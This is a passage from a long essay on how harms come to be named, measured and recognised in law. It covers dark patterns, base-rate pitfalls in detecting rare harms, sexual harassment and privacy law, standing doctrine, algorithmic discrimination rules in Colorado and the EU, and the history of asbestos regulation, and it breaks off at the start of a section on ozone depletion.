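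The types that American regulators have since pursued hardest were rare in the crawl. Only 31 sites had subscriptions that were hard to cancel, and 13 had hidden ones. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, secured a $2.5 billion settlement from Amazon over its Prime subscriptions, as Chubb recounts in *From JustAnswer to Instacart*. The FTC used the term "dark patterns". In *FTC’s Landmark $2.5 Billion Amazon Settlement*, the lawyers at Katten thought that none of the screenshots in the FTC's complaint looked wrong individually, and that the alleged burden on customers came from the whole sequence. A crawler that collects separate pieces of text and never tries to cancel a subscription would probably miss that. The FTC did not need to know how common the practice was, because its case depended on what Amazon did.

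General rules have been harder to secure than settlements. A federal court threw out the FTC's "click to cancel" rule in July 2025, and the agency restarted the rulemaking process in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *FTC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Gets New Life* (2026). The FTC has kept bringing cases in the meantime. In June 2026 it persuaded a court to temporarily halt an alleged network of subscription traps involving 15 corporations (Regulatory Oversight, *FTC Cracks Down on Alleged Quarter Billion Dollar Subscription Trap Enterprise*, 2026).

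In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would ban dark patterns, with fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban would cover *falsely* claiming that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). That is closer to the criterion used to identify the 183 sites than to the one used to identify the 1,254. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the proposal but think parts of the text still need clarifying. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

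### When the harm is rare

A measuring tool can be right most of the time and still miss most of what it is meant to find. Before their crawl, Mathur and colleagues tested two services that classify websites. They labelled 500 random sites by hand and found 57 shops. One service classified 89 per cent correctly but missed 93 per cent of the shops. Labelling every site "not a shop" would have been about as accurate, since 443 of the 500 were not shops. The researchers chose the other service, which missed 18 per cent of the shops.

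That service found too few cases. With rare harms there is also a danger of finding far too many. Suppose that a harm affects 0.1 per cent of people, and that a test for it has a *sensitivity* of 80 per cent, meaning that it flags 80 per cent of those affected. Its *specificity* is 99 per cent, meaning that it correctly clears 99 per cent of those not affected. For 100,000 people the results are:

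| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not affected | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 people flagged, about 7 per cent, have suffered the harm, and the rest are false alarms. Treating the share of people flagged as the rate of harm would give 1.08 per cent, nearly eleven times the true rate.

The same test would be right in about 98 per cent of the cases it flagged if the harm were as common as harassment was among the women in the 1981 survey, 42 per cent of whom had experienced it. It does worse on a rare harm because there are so many unaffected people it could flag wrongly. Loose criteria are therefore especially damaging when a harm is rare, since they let in borderline cases and so lower the specificity. Raising the sensitivity to 100 per cent would only bring the share of correct flags up to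 9 per cent, whereas raising the specificity to 99.9 per cent would bring it to 44 per cent.

A researcher who knows a test's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.01079 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, which is correct. But if the researcher believes the specificity is 98.9 per cent when it is really 99, the formula gives a rate below zero. For a rare harm, the correction requires knowing the test's accuracy more precisely than anyone is likely to. It is usually safer to have a person check each flagged case against stricter criteria, which in this example means reading 1,079 files instead of 100,000. This check would not find the 20 people the test missed.

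In a survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, 0.3 per cent of men reported actual or attempted rape or assault, and the board warned that men and women may have meant different things by this. The whole figure could come from three men in every thousand reading the question differently. The same problem can affect any search for a rare AI harm, including the delusions linked to chatbots that researchers have looked for in hospital records.

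### Defining erasure before measuring it

Some researchers are trying to settle the definition of an AI harm before there are many competing numbers for it. "Erasure" is their word for what happens when a language system leaves out or plays down a group, a topic or a point of view. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds such systems), found that existing definitions tended to be either too broad to measure or tied to a single setting, such as the labelling of images. They propose six things that researchers should specify first, and illustrate them with a system that summarises news:

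| Component | What to specify | In the news example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the system may have erased | The role of police officers in a shooting |
| Object of analysis | Where to look for the erasure | A summary stating that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting" |
| Background conditions | The existing pattern that the system ought not to repeat | The media's habit of playing down police use of deadly force |
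| Base knowledge | The information that the output should reflect | The original article |
| Alternative | A better output | "police officers shot and killed him" |
| De-emphasis | How the output plays the target down | Wording that obscures who did the shooting |

Specifying the base knowledge prevents unfair accusations of erasure. For example, a summary does not erase someone's nationality if the article never mentioned it. Researchers who specify the alternative must also say what they would have accepted instead. Liu and colleagues found that the nine papers they reviewed rarely did this.

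One of those papers measured "geographic erasure", which occurs when a language model names a country too seldom. The paper compared the model's probability of completing "I am from" with each country's name to that country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues argue that it is unclear what these numbers measure, because the paper leaves two questions open. It doesn't establish why the model should match the distribution of English speakers rather than, say, that of its own users, or whether the harm is to a country such as Pakistan or to the English speakers who live there.

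Their template does not produce a rate, and two teams could fill it in differently and get different results, though a reader could see why. A team also cannot use the template to decide which patterns are unjust, or what a good answer would be when people disagree. Another of the nine papers discusses the question "What gives life to the body?", which different traditions answer differently. After filling in the template, a team would still need to check that independent judges agree on which outputs qualify, as Mathur and colleagues did for dark patterns.

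### What counting leaves out

Many critics object that measurement narrows a harm to whatever someone can count. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) discuss an AI system that decides on loans. It might count as fair if it approves the same share of applicants from each group, or if each group has the same rate of false positives, meaning people who get a loan they cannot repay. A system can almost never satisfy all such measures at once. The choice between them matters because, in simulations by other researchers, equalising approval rates sometimes harmed the disadvantaged group by giving people loans they could not repay, and they defaulted. Some values also have no obvious metric. Mental safety, for example, is much harder to quantify than the risk of dying from a disease.

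Buijsman and Veluwenkamp reply that researchers should justify a metric in two steps. They should first ask what the concept is for in the setting at hand, and choose a specific version of it accordingly. Fairness in a court may mainly require consistent procedure, while in health care it may mainly require equal access. They should then derive the metric from that version. Critics can challenge either step. This approach seems right, but it doesn't prevent the narrowing. Once officials have a number to work with, they can still overlook a part of the harm that has no metric.

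The 1981 harassment survey listed seven behaviours. Kate Harps, the Cornell secretary whose boss found fault with her typing and her clothes after she stopped dating him, would have had trouble fitting that treatment into any of them. But the survey also corrected its designers' initial concept of harassment. Most discussion until then had been about supervisors who abused their power over subordinates. When the Merit Systems Protection Board asked women to describe one incident in detail, 63 per cent named a co-worker or other employee without authority over them, and 37 per cent named a supervisor.

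## How a harm gains recognition in law

When the Merit Systems Protection Board published its survey of sexual harassment in 1981, American courts had been disagreeing for seven years about whether such conduct was illegal. A harm can gain recognition in law in at least four ways. Judges can extend an existing legal category to cover it. Judges or legislators can create a new civil wrong, which lets the injured person sue. Legislators can create a new criminal offence, which lets the police intervene. States can also agree on a crime by treaty, which is useful when a state is doing the harm and its own law permits it.

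### Stretching an existing category: sexual harassment

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate against workers because of their sex. It did not mention sexual advances, so a woman who lost her job for refusing her boss had to persuade a judge that this was sex discrimination.

Paulette Barnes lost her discrimination case, *Barnes v. Train*, in August 1974, some months before the Ithaca group settled on the phrase "sexual harassment". The court held that her supervisor had acted against her because she refused an affair, not because she was a woman. However inexcusable his conduct might have been, the court saw only "an inharmonious personal relationship", in a passage quoted in the later appeal ruling, published by Justia. The court seems to have understood what had happened to Barnes, but it did not accept that it was discrimination.

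Diane Williams, who worked for the Justice Department, had better luck. According to the court's opinion, reproduced by Alexander Street, she said that she had got on well with her supervisor until she refused his advance in June 1972. Unwarranted reprimands followed, and by late September she was out of a job. In April 1976, in *Williams v. Saxbe*, Judge Charles Richey became the first federal judge to rule that such treatment could violate Title VII. The winning argument, which the appeal court in Barnes's case also adopted in July 1977, went roughly like this:

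1. An employer may not impose a condition of employment on someone because of her sex.
2. The supervisor made sex with him a condition of keeping the job.
3. He would not have imposed that condition on a man.
4. He therefore imposed it because of her sex, even though he punished only the women who refused.

Other judges were still unconvinced. In November 1976 a New Jersey court ruled against Adrienne Tomkins, holding that even a "sexually motivated assault" by a supervisor was not sex discrimination. In the opinion, also in Alexander Street's collection, the judge counted three of the four earlier rulings as support and warned that the country would need ten times as many federal trial judges if such claims were allowed. An appeal court reversed the decision a year later. Baker reports that more than seventy courts have since cited the appeal ruling in Barnes's case.

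Both Richey and the appeal judges noticed an odd consequence of the argument. A bisexual supervisor who demanded sex from men and women alike would fail step 3, and so would not be discriminating. His victims would be no better off than those of other harassers, but the category covers only unequal treatment.

Catharine MacKinnon's 1979 book offered a way around this. As Nussbaum explains, MacKinnon gave judges two arguments. The first, the "difference" argument, is that sexual harassment is discrimination because the harasser treats women differently from men. The second, the "dominance" argument, is that it is discrimination because it helps keep women subordinate to men, so a judge need not ask what the harasser would have done to a man. MacKinnon preferred the dominance argument but prudently maintained that the difference argument was enough, so a cautious judge could agree with her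 while changing the law very little.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then issued guidelines covering both demands for sex in return for job benefits and a hostile working environment. Gender Equalities at Work, a British research project, dates them to 1980, but Baker says the commission proposed them after congressional hearings in 1979 and adopted them in 1981. The guidelines survived a hostile Senate hearing that year, but the Reagan administration weakened enforcement.

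The Supreme Court first ruled on workplace sexual harassment in 1986, in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson*. Mechelle Vinson, a bank employee, said that her supervisor had pressured her into sex for years. The trial court had found that any sexual relationship was voluntary. According to EEOC guidance, the justices decided that she could still have a claim, because the test was whether she had welcomed the advances. They also held that harassment that creates a hostile environment is a form of sex discrimination, according to Lumen Learning's summary of the ruling.

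In Britain, campaigners tried legislation and litigation at about the same time. The Sex Discrimination Act 1975 barred employers from treating women worse than men because of their sex, but like Title VII it did not mention harassment. Gender Equalities at Work recounts how the National Council for Civil Liberties collected survey evidence in 1982 and helped draft a bill that would have defined harassment as discrimination. When the Labour MP Jo Richardson presented the bill in December 1983, some members interrupted her remarks about sexist calendars. The House of Commons, which was 97 per cent male, rejected it by 198 votes to 118.

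Some women won individual cases in 1983, but the first definitive ruling on sexual harassment came in 1986. Two male colleagues of Jean Porcelli, a school laboratory technician in Scotland, had used lewd insults to try to drive her out of her job. They were not seeking sex, and a defender could argue that they would have treated a man they disliked just as badly. The judges ruled that the men had chosen "a particular kind of weapon" that they would not have used against a man. Porcelli's case took two years and, by her own account, damaged her health and career, but it did not require a majority in Parliament, which campaigners had just failed to get.

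Stretching an existing legal category to cover a new harm saves a great deal of work, because the courts, remedies and precedents already exist. But victims have to describe their injuries in terms of the old category, and harms outside it remain uncovered. Title VII, for example, applies only to employers with at least fifteen workers, and it does not cover harassment by a landlord. A new statute can be narrower than a stretched one. Wisconsin's legislature wrote harassment into the state's employment law in 1978, but Baker notes that the definition covered only the most severe forms. Michigan passed a much broader law in 1980.

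### A new civil wrong: privacy

In December 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, published *The Right to Privacy* in the *Harvard Law Review*. Portable cameras and gossip columns had made it easy to expose people's private lives, and Warren and Brandeis examined whether existing law covered this harm. Libel law protected a person's reputation, but a true story could hurt someone without being libellous. Contract law could restrain a photographer hired by the sitter, but not a stranger with a camera. The nearest fit was the rule that nobody may publish another person's private letters. Courts enforced it even for letters with no literary or commercial value, so Warren and Brandeis argued that it must rest on a more general right "to be let alone" rather than on property.

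Even the people who proposed a new right to privacy presented it as something judges had been enforcing all along. New York's highest court disagreed in 1902, in a case against a flour company that had printed about 25,000 posters with a portrait of a young woman, Abigail Roberson, without asking her. The court rejected her claim by four votes to three because it could find no precedent and feared a flood of lawsuits. It suggested that the legislature might act, and in 1903 the legislature did, but only against the use of a person's name or picture for advertising or trade.

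Three years after *Roberson*, the Supreme Court of Georgia reached the opposite result on similar facts, unanimously recognising a right to privacy in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905). The insurer had published a photograph of the artist Paolo Pavesich beside an invented statement in which he praised its policies. Both courts knew the concept, since both discussed Warren and Brandeis's article, but they disagreed about whether judges were entitled to use it without a statute.

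Other states followed over several decades, and by 1960 there were more than 300 cases. William Prosser, a leading scholar of civil wrongs, sorted them in an article called *Privacy* and concluded that "privacy" was really four wrongs:

- *Intrusion* on someone's seclusion or private affairs.
- *Public disclosure* of embarrassing private facts.
- *False light*, meaning publicity that gives a false impression of someone.
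- *Appropriation* of someone's name or likeness for one's own advantage.

Judges liked the list of four wrongs because it gave each one its own criteria, and most states adopted some or all of it. Critics, including the law professors Neil Richards and Daniel Solove, have since argued that it also stopped the law from developing. Suppose a shop sells its records of a customer's purchases to a data broker. The shop did not intrude, since the customer handed over the information, and the shop told one company, not the public. None of the four wrongs clearly covers the sale, though many customers would call it an invasion of privacy.

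### A new offence: stalking

Following a woman home once is usually lawful, and so is telephoning her, writing to her or waiting outside her office. Before 1990, American police could often do little about someone who did all of these every day unless he made an explicit threat or attacked her. In July 1989 an obsessed fan shot the actress Rebecca Schaeffer dead at her door in Los Angeles. Her murder added to the pressure on legislators, as did the killings in Orange County of women who had sought protection from the men who later murdered them.

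California passed the first American stalking law in 1990. It made a pattern of behaviour a crime, even if no single act in the pattern was. The law defined a stalker as someone who wilfully, maliciously and repeatedly followed or harassed another person, and who made a credible threat intended to put that person in reasonable fear of death or serious injury. About thirty states had a stalking law by the end of 1992, and every state had one by the middle of the decade. The laws spread quickly because a criminal statute is easy to copy and few politicians wanted to oppose a law against stalking.

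California's stalking law and some of the laws copied from it needed amending. California required a credible threat, which excluded a man who kept turning up but never threatened anyone, so many later laws dropped or loosened that requirement, as a federal model code recommended in 1993. Dropping too much could make a law too vague. In 1996 the highest courts for criminal cases in Kansas and Texas struck down early versions of their states' laws for vagueness, partly because the laws punished conduct that "annoyed" someone without saying how annoying it had to be. Courts demand tighter criteria for crimes than for civil wrongs, where vagueness makes lawsuits uncertain, because a vague criminal law can put people in prison for conduct they could not have known was illegal. Legislators in a hurry may not supply those criteria.

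### A new treaty crime: genocide

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish Jewish lawyer, worked toward the concept of genocide for more than a decade before he named it. In 1933 he proposed that states treat the destruction of a group as an international crime of "barbarity", and the destruction of its culture as "vandalism". States did not adopt the proposal. He fled Poland after the German invasion, and in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944) he coined "genocide" from the Greek word for a people or tribe and the Latin for killing.

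Mass murder was already a crime almost everywhere. Lemkin argued that someone who kills people in order to destroy their group commits a further wrong, and that a government must not be able to make it legal in its own country. The Nuremberg prosecutors used his word "genocide" in their 1945 indictment, but the judges did not use it in their 1946 judgment. They convicted defendants of war crimes and crimes against humanity, and mostly limited the latter to acts connected with the war.

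The Genocide Convention, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1948, defines genocide as killing or certain other acts committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The negotiators left out most of what Lemkin had called cultural genocide. They also left out political groups, partly because the Soviet Union insisted on it. A treaty needs the consent of states, and states are unlikely to agree to a definition that covers their own conduct.

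Legal recognition of a harm creates a duty or a penalty, but someone still has to enforce it. Genocide had a name, a definition and a treaty for half a century before an international court convicted anyone of it. The first conviction came in September 1998, when the tribunal for Rwanda found Jean-Paul Akayesu, a former mayor, guilty. For decades there had been no international court to try such cases, and the powers that could have set one up were divided for most of the Cold War.

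### The concrete-injury requirement

Even when a statute clearly forbids something, an American harmed by a violation may not be able to sue in federal court. The Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that a plaintiff must have an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Since 2016 it has particularly emphasized that the injury must be *concrete*.

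In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a website that sold profiles of people had described Thomas Robins as a well-off married father with a graduate degree. Robins said that all of this was false and hurt his search for work, and he sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which requires companies that report on consumers to take care over accuracy. The Supreme Court held that a breach of the statute was not automatically a concrete injury, since a wrong postcode, for example, might hurt nobody. An intangible injury could be concrete. In deciding whether it was, courts should consider what Congress had judged to be harmful and whether the injury closely resembled one that courts had traditionally accepted. The justices sent the case back, and a lower court found that Robins's injury was concrete.

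*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made the requirement stricter. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had put a warning on some people's files that their names matched those on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, after comparing only first and last names. Sergio Ramirez discovered this when a dealer refused to sell him a car, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same false warning. The court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a third party had suffered a concrete injury from the warning itself, because their case resembled defamation. The other 6,332 could not recover damages for the risk that someone would later read the warning in their files.

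The test is sensible in that courts should not spend their time on technical breaches that hurt nobody, and a statute that lets thousands of unharmed people claim damages can ruin a company over a trivial mistake. But the more novel a harm is, the less likely it is to have a close match in the old cases. The court now lists intrusion on seclusion and disclosure of private information among the traditional harms, yet a New York judge could have dismissed both in 1902 for lacking any tradition.

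Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove argue in *Privacy Harms* (2022) that courts miss many injuries because they are small, spread over many people, or still in the future. A company that misuses the data of ten million people may cause each of them a little worry and lost time. No single injury looks worth a lawsuit, though the total may be very large. People whose data has been stolen may not learn for years whether anyone will use it, or which of several thefts was to blame. Citron and Solove's typology includes physical, economic, reputational and psychological harms, discrimination, and harms to autonomy and relationships. Manipulating people's choices, for instance, harms their autonomy even if they lose no money.

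They also propose asking what a lawsuit is for. Requiring proof of harm is reasonable if the aim is compensation, but such proof matters much less if the aim is to deter companies from breaking the law. This second proposal seems more useful for harms without a settled concept, because a judge would not have to accept the concept first. But it would give private lawyers a good deal of power to punish breaches that may have done no damage, which is roughly what the majority in *TransUnion* feared.

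The injury requirement applies in federal courts, while state courts follow their own rules, some of them looser. A government agency enforcing a statute does not have to show that it suffered an injury itself. Legislators who want to regulate an intangible harm therefore have a reason to assign enforcement to a regulator or an attorney general, although the harm then goes unpunished if that official has other priorities.

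### Does new technology need new law?

In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook argued at a conference on the law of cyberspace that it should not be a separate subject. *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* uses the example of cases about horse sales, people kicked by horses, and veterinary care. Easterbrook thought a course that collected these cases would be shallow, because students learn more about such disputes by studying sales, injuries and professional negligence in general. He thought the same was true of cases about computers. He added that rules made specially for computers would probably be mistaken, because lawmakers understood the technology poorly and it changed fast.

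Lawrence Lessig replied in 1999, in *The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach*, that studying cyberspace could teach something general about law. Software controls what people can do online, often more effectively than a statute. Those who write it may remove protections that the law had taken for granted, so the protection people get from a legal rule can change while the rule stays the same. Moor's conceptual vacuums, such as the one over computer programs, are a related reason for doubt.

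The histories above partly support both sides. Courts brought sexual harassment under Title VII, as Easterbrook might have expected, but this took more than a decade of litigation. Prosecutors found no existing crime that covered stalking. Easterbrook's warning about haste also fits the Kansas and Texas stalking laws, although these had little to do with technology. The dispute is hard to settle in the abstract because "existing law covers it" can mean either that a sympathetic judge could fit the harm into a category or that a victim would in practice discover the harm, prove it and win. These can differ greatly, as they do for algorithmic discrimination.

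### Algorithmic discrimination

An early case came from St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where a member of staff wrote a program in the late 1970s to do the first sorting of applicants. The program was designed to imitate the decisions of the human selectors, and it did so well, including their habit of marking down women and people with non-European names. Two of the school's doctors noticed the pattern and reported it, and in 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had broken the law. The Race Relations Act of 1976 already forbade what the program did, so the commission needed no new category. The program also made the bias easier to prove, because investigators could read the rule it followed, which they could not do with a human selector.

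Later systems learned their own rules from data. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst explained how such a system can discriminate without anyone intending it. If an employer trains a system on past hires, and past managers undervalued women, the system will learn to undervalue them too. Removing sex from the data may not help, because other facts, such as a gap in employment, can indicate a person's sex.

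American law has a category for unintentional discrimination, called *disparate impact*. A claimant first shows that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business, but the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed. This category fits algorithmic discrimination but may excuse much of it. Barocas and Selbst worried that a system could meet the employer's defence by accurately predicting something relevant to the job, even if it is accurate only because it reproduces earlier unfairness.

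Claimants have had some success under existing law. In 2023 the EEOC obtained $365,000 from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had discovered this by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday for discrimination, saying he had applied for more than a hundred jobs through its software and got none of them. One rejection had arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2025 a federal judge let his age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants too. In both cases an applicant had to guess from outside what the software was doing, which most rejected applicants will never try to do.

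The European Commission's *AI Act* page argues that new rules are needed because existing legislation gives some protection but not enough. It is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the system has treated someone unfairly. This argument is about evidence and does not require a new concept of discrimination, so someone who agrees with Easterbrook about categories could accept it.

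Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) introduced a new category, "algorithmic discrimination", defined as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in *unlawful* differential treatment or impact on the basis of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Because of the word "unlawful", what counted as discrimination still depended on older laws. The bill's new requirement was that companies that made or used such systems take reasonable care to prevent discrimination before anyone complained.

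The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, and in April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) describes the case as a clash between developers' free-speech rights and the idea of algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the state was violating constitutional equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which drops the term "algorithmic discrimination".

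| | 2024 act (never in operation) | 2026 act (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Tell people that a system will influence an important decision about them |
| Checks in advance | Risk-management programme and yearly impact assessments | None of these; companies keep records for three years |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data, appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review where "commercially reasonable" |
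| What makes discrimination unlawful | Existing anti-discrimination law | Existing anti-discrimination law |

In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, EPIC, a privacy group, regrets the loss of the duty of care and the testing requirements, which it had supported. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is more favourable, and describes a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its real-world outcomes. That description is only partly right, because most of the new duties concern notice and explanation, and the rules about discriminatory outcomes are the ones Colorado already had.

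*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, offers a better comparison, likening Colorado's new act to the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That statute, which was at issue in *Spokeo* and *TransUnion*, gives people a right to know what a company has reported about them and to correct it. The Colorado act also makes it harder for companies to avoid responsibility for discrimination, because it requires courts to divide fault between the maker and the user of a system and voids contracts that shift all liability to one of them.

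A rejected applicant in Colorado should therefore be able to learn that software influenced the decision, which the applicants to iTutorGroup and Workday had to work out for themselves. She will still have to prove discrimination under the old law, and a notice about her own case will not show how the system treated everyone else. Only the state attorney general can enforce the new duties, and in most cases he must first give a company sixty days to correct a violation. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) quotes the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The Chamber wants a firmer guarantee and a grace period of at least a year. The promise is unhelpful to victims, because algorithmic discrimination is often unintentional. California's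 rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that they apply only where a system substantially replaces human judgement. Colorado's rules also cover systems that merely influence it.

The European Union kept its new AI Act but postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. Among other things, the rules require the makers of these systems to examine their training data for bias. The rules were due to apply in August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, they will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes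 "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only given itself more time.

One official reason for the delay is that the technical standards are not ready. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the act, so they will largely determine what examining a system for bias means in practice. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 the bodies had published one standard, on quality management.

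## How long naming, measurement and legal recognition have taken

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI should start to apply in December 2027. That will be three years after the EU adopted the AI Act, 39 years after the Commission for Racial Equality found that the admissions program at St George's had broken the law, and nearly half a century after a member of staff wrote the program. The law can look quick or slow depending on which of these events is used as the starting point.

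To compare harms fairly, one has to record the same dates for each:

1. *First exposure*, when the practice or substance starts to affect people.
2. *First documented warning*, when somebody puts in writing that it is doing damage or will do so.
3. *Name*, when a term that others take up first appears.
4. *First systematic measure*, when somebody counts cases using stated criteria and a known denominator.
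5. *First legal recognition*, by a court, statute, regulator or treaty.
6. *First effective enforcement*, when the law starts to change what the people causing the harm do. This is usually the hardest to date.

The length of a lag depends on which two of these dates it is measured between. The term "sexual harassment" appeared in 1975. A claim first succeeded before a federal judge one year later, federal guidelines followed about five years after the term appeared, and the issue reached the Supreme Court after eleven. But the conduct is far older than the term. In 1874 the novelist Louisa May Alcott published an account of working as a servant at eighteen for a man who gave her the heaviest chores after she refused to keep him company. Counting from that account, the issue took 112 years to reach the Supreme Court. The shorter figures measure how quickly American institutions dealt with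 a complaint that already had a name, and leave out everyone who was harassed before 1975.

### Asbestos

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies of hazards. Its contributors had to say when the first credible warning came and when the authorities acted. *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that compares the cases, reports gaps of years or decades between the two, and in some cases of more than a century.

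Asbestos is among the slowest cases. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* concentrates on Britain, where Turner Brothers had an asbestos factory in Rochdale from 1880. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs. Under the microscope, the dust particles were jagged, like broken glass. Two more women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. Policy-makers received these reports and ignored them, although nobody had refuted them.

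In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a patient who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man said he was the only one still alive of the ten people in his workroom when he started. Murray described the case to a government inquiry into industrial diseases in 1906, but said that factories now took considerable trouble to control the dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list, and nobody checked whether the other nine had died. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about fifty deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918, well before any government had concluded that asbestos work was dangerous, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

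The name came from W. Cooke, a pathologist who examined the body of Nellie Kershaw, a Rochdale worker. His 1924 article had "fibrosis of the lungs due to the inhalation of asbestos dust" in its title, and his 1927 article had "pulmonary asbestosis". The first systematic measure followed in 1930. Two government inspectors, Merewether and Price, studied 363 workers and found asbestosis in a quarter of them. The rate was 66 per cent among those with at least twenty years in the job and zero among those with less than four. The inspectors probably underestimated the overall rate, because they examined only current employees and so missed anyone who had left through illness. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust, with medical checks and compensation.

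Asbestosis got its name 29 years after Deane's warning, and the law followed only four years later. The law did little. The authorities brought two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968, and the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, leaving out people who used the product, such as insulation workers. That omission also distorted the evidence, because researchers mostly studied factories. The American doctor Irving Selikoff could not get company records, so he used trade union records and found asbestosis in 339 of 392 insulation workers with at least twenty years' exposure.

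Asbestos also turned out to cause cancer. Reports of lung cancer in asbestos workers appeared in the 1930s, and Germany made it a compensable industrial disease in 1943. In Britain, Richard Doll found in 1955 that long-serving Rochdale workers had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. Turner Brothers' directors tried to suppress his results. The British government took about another thirty years to accept lung cancer for compensation, and then only in workers who also had asbestosis. Even a few months' exposure seemed to be enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 cases and traced all but two to earlier contact with asbestos. Some patients had played on waste dumps as children.

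Gee and Greenberg attribute much of the delay to what they call the "latency lacuna". Asbestos diseases take ten to forty years to appear. By the time researchers can show that a given level of dust was dangerous, factories have usually reduced it, and their owners can say that the evidence only reflects past conditions. Nobody can prove them wrong for another few decades, and then the owners can make the same argument again. Murray had made this argument in 1906. Healthy survivors also made the work look safer than it was. When Gee visited asbestos factories in the 1980s as a trade union adviser, workers told him about retired colleagues who came to the annual pensioners' party in good health. This evidence left out the workers who had died. Deane had warned about this mistake in 1898 and had asked for mortality statistics.

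In 1982 British television showed a documentary about Alice Jefferson, who had developed mesothelioma at 47 after working in a Yorkshire asbestos factory for a few months. The government responded by tightening dust limits and, in 1984, requiring licences for work with asbestos. France banned all asbestos in 1997. Britain decided on a ban in 1998, a hundred years after Deane's report, and the EU followed in 1999 but gave its members until 2005 to comply. Canada, which mined asbestos, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost in 2001. Gee and Greenberg cite a study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 cases expected by 2030.

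The American end date is harder to settle. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) recounts that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned asbestos in 1989, but an appeal court struck the ban down in 1991. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of white asbestos. Chemical companies challenged the new rule as too strict, while a union and several health groups challenged it as too weak. The same appeal court dismissed all the challenges on 19 November 2026, holding in *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026) that none of the challengers had standing, the requirement that also defeated most of the plaintiffs in *TransUnion*. Counting from the insurers' decision in 1918, an American ban took 71 years if the 1989 ban counts, or 106 if it does not.

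### Ozone depletion

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use in the 1930s as refrigerants and later as propellants in spray cans. Manufacturers liked them because they hardly react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that this was also what made them dangerous. CFCs would last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Two reactions would then follow:

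Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

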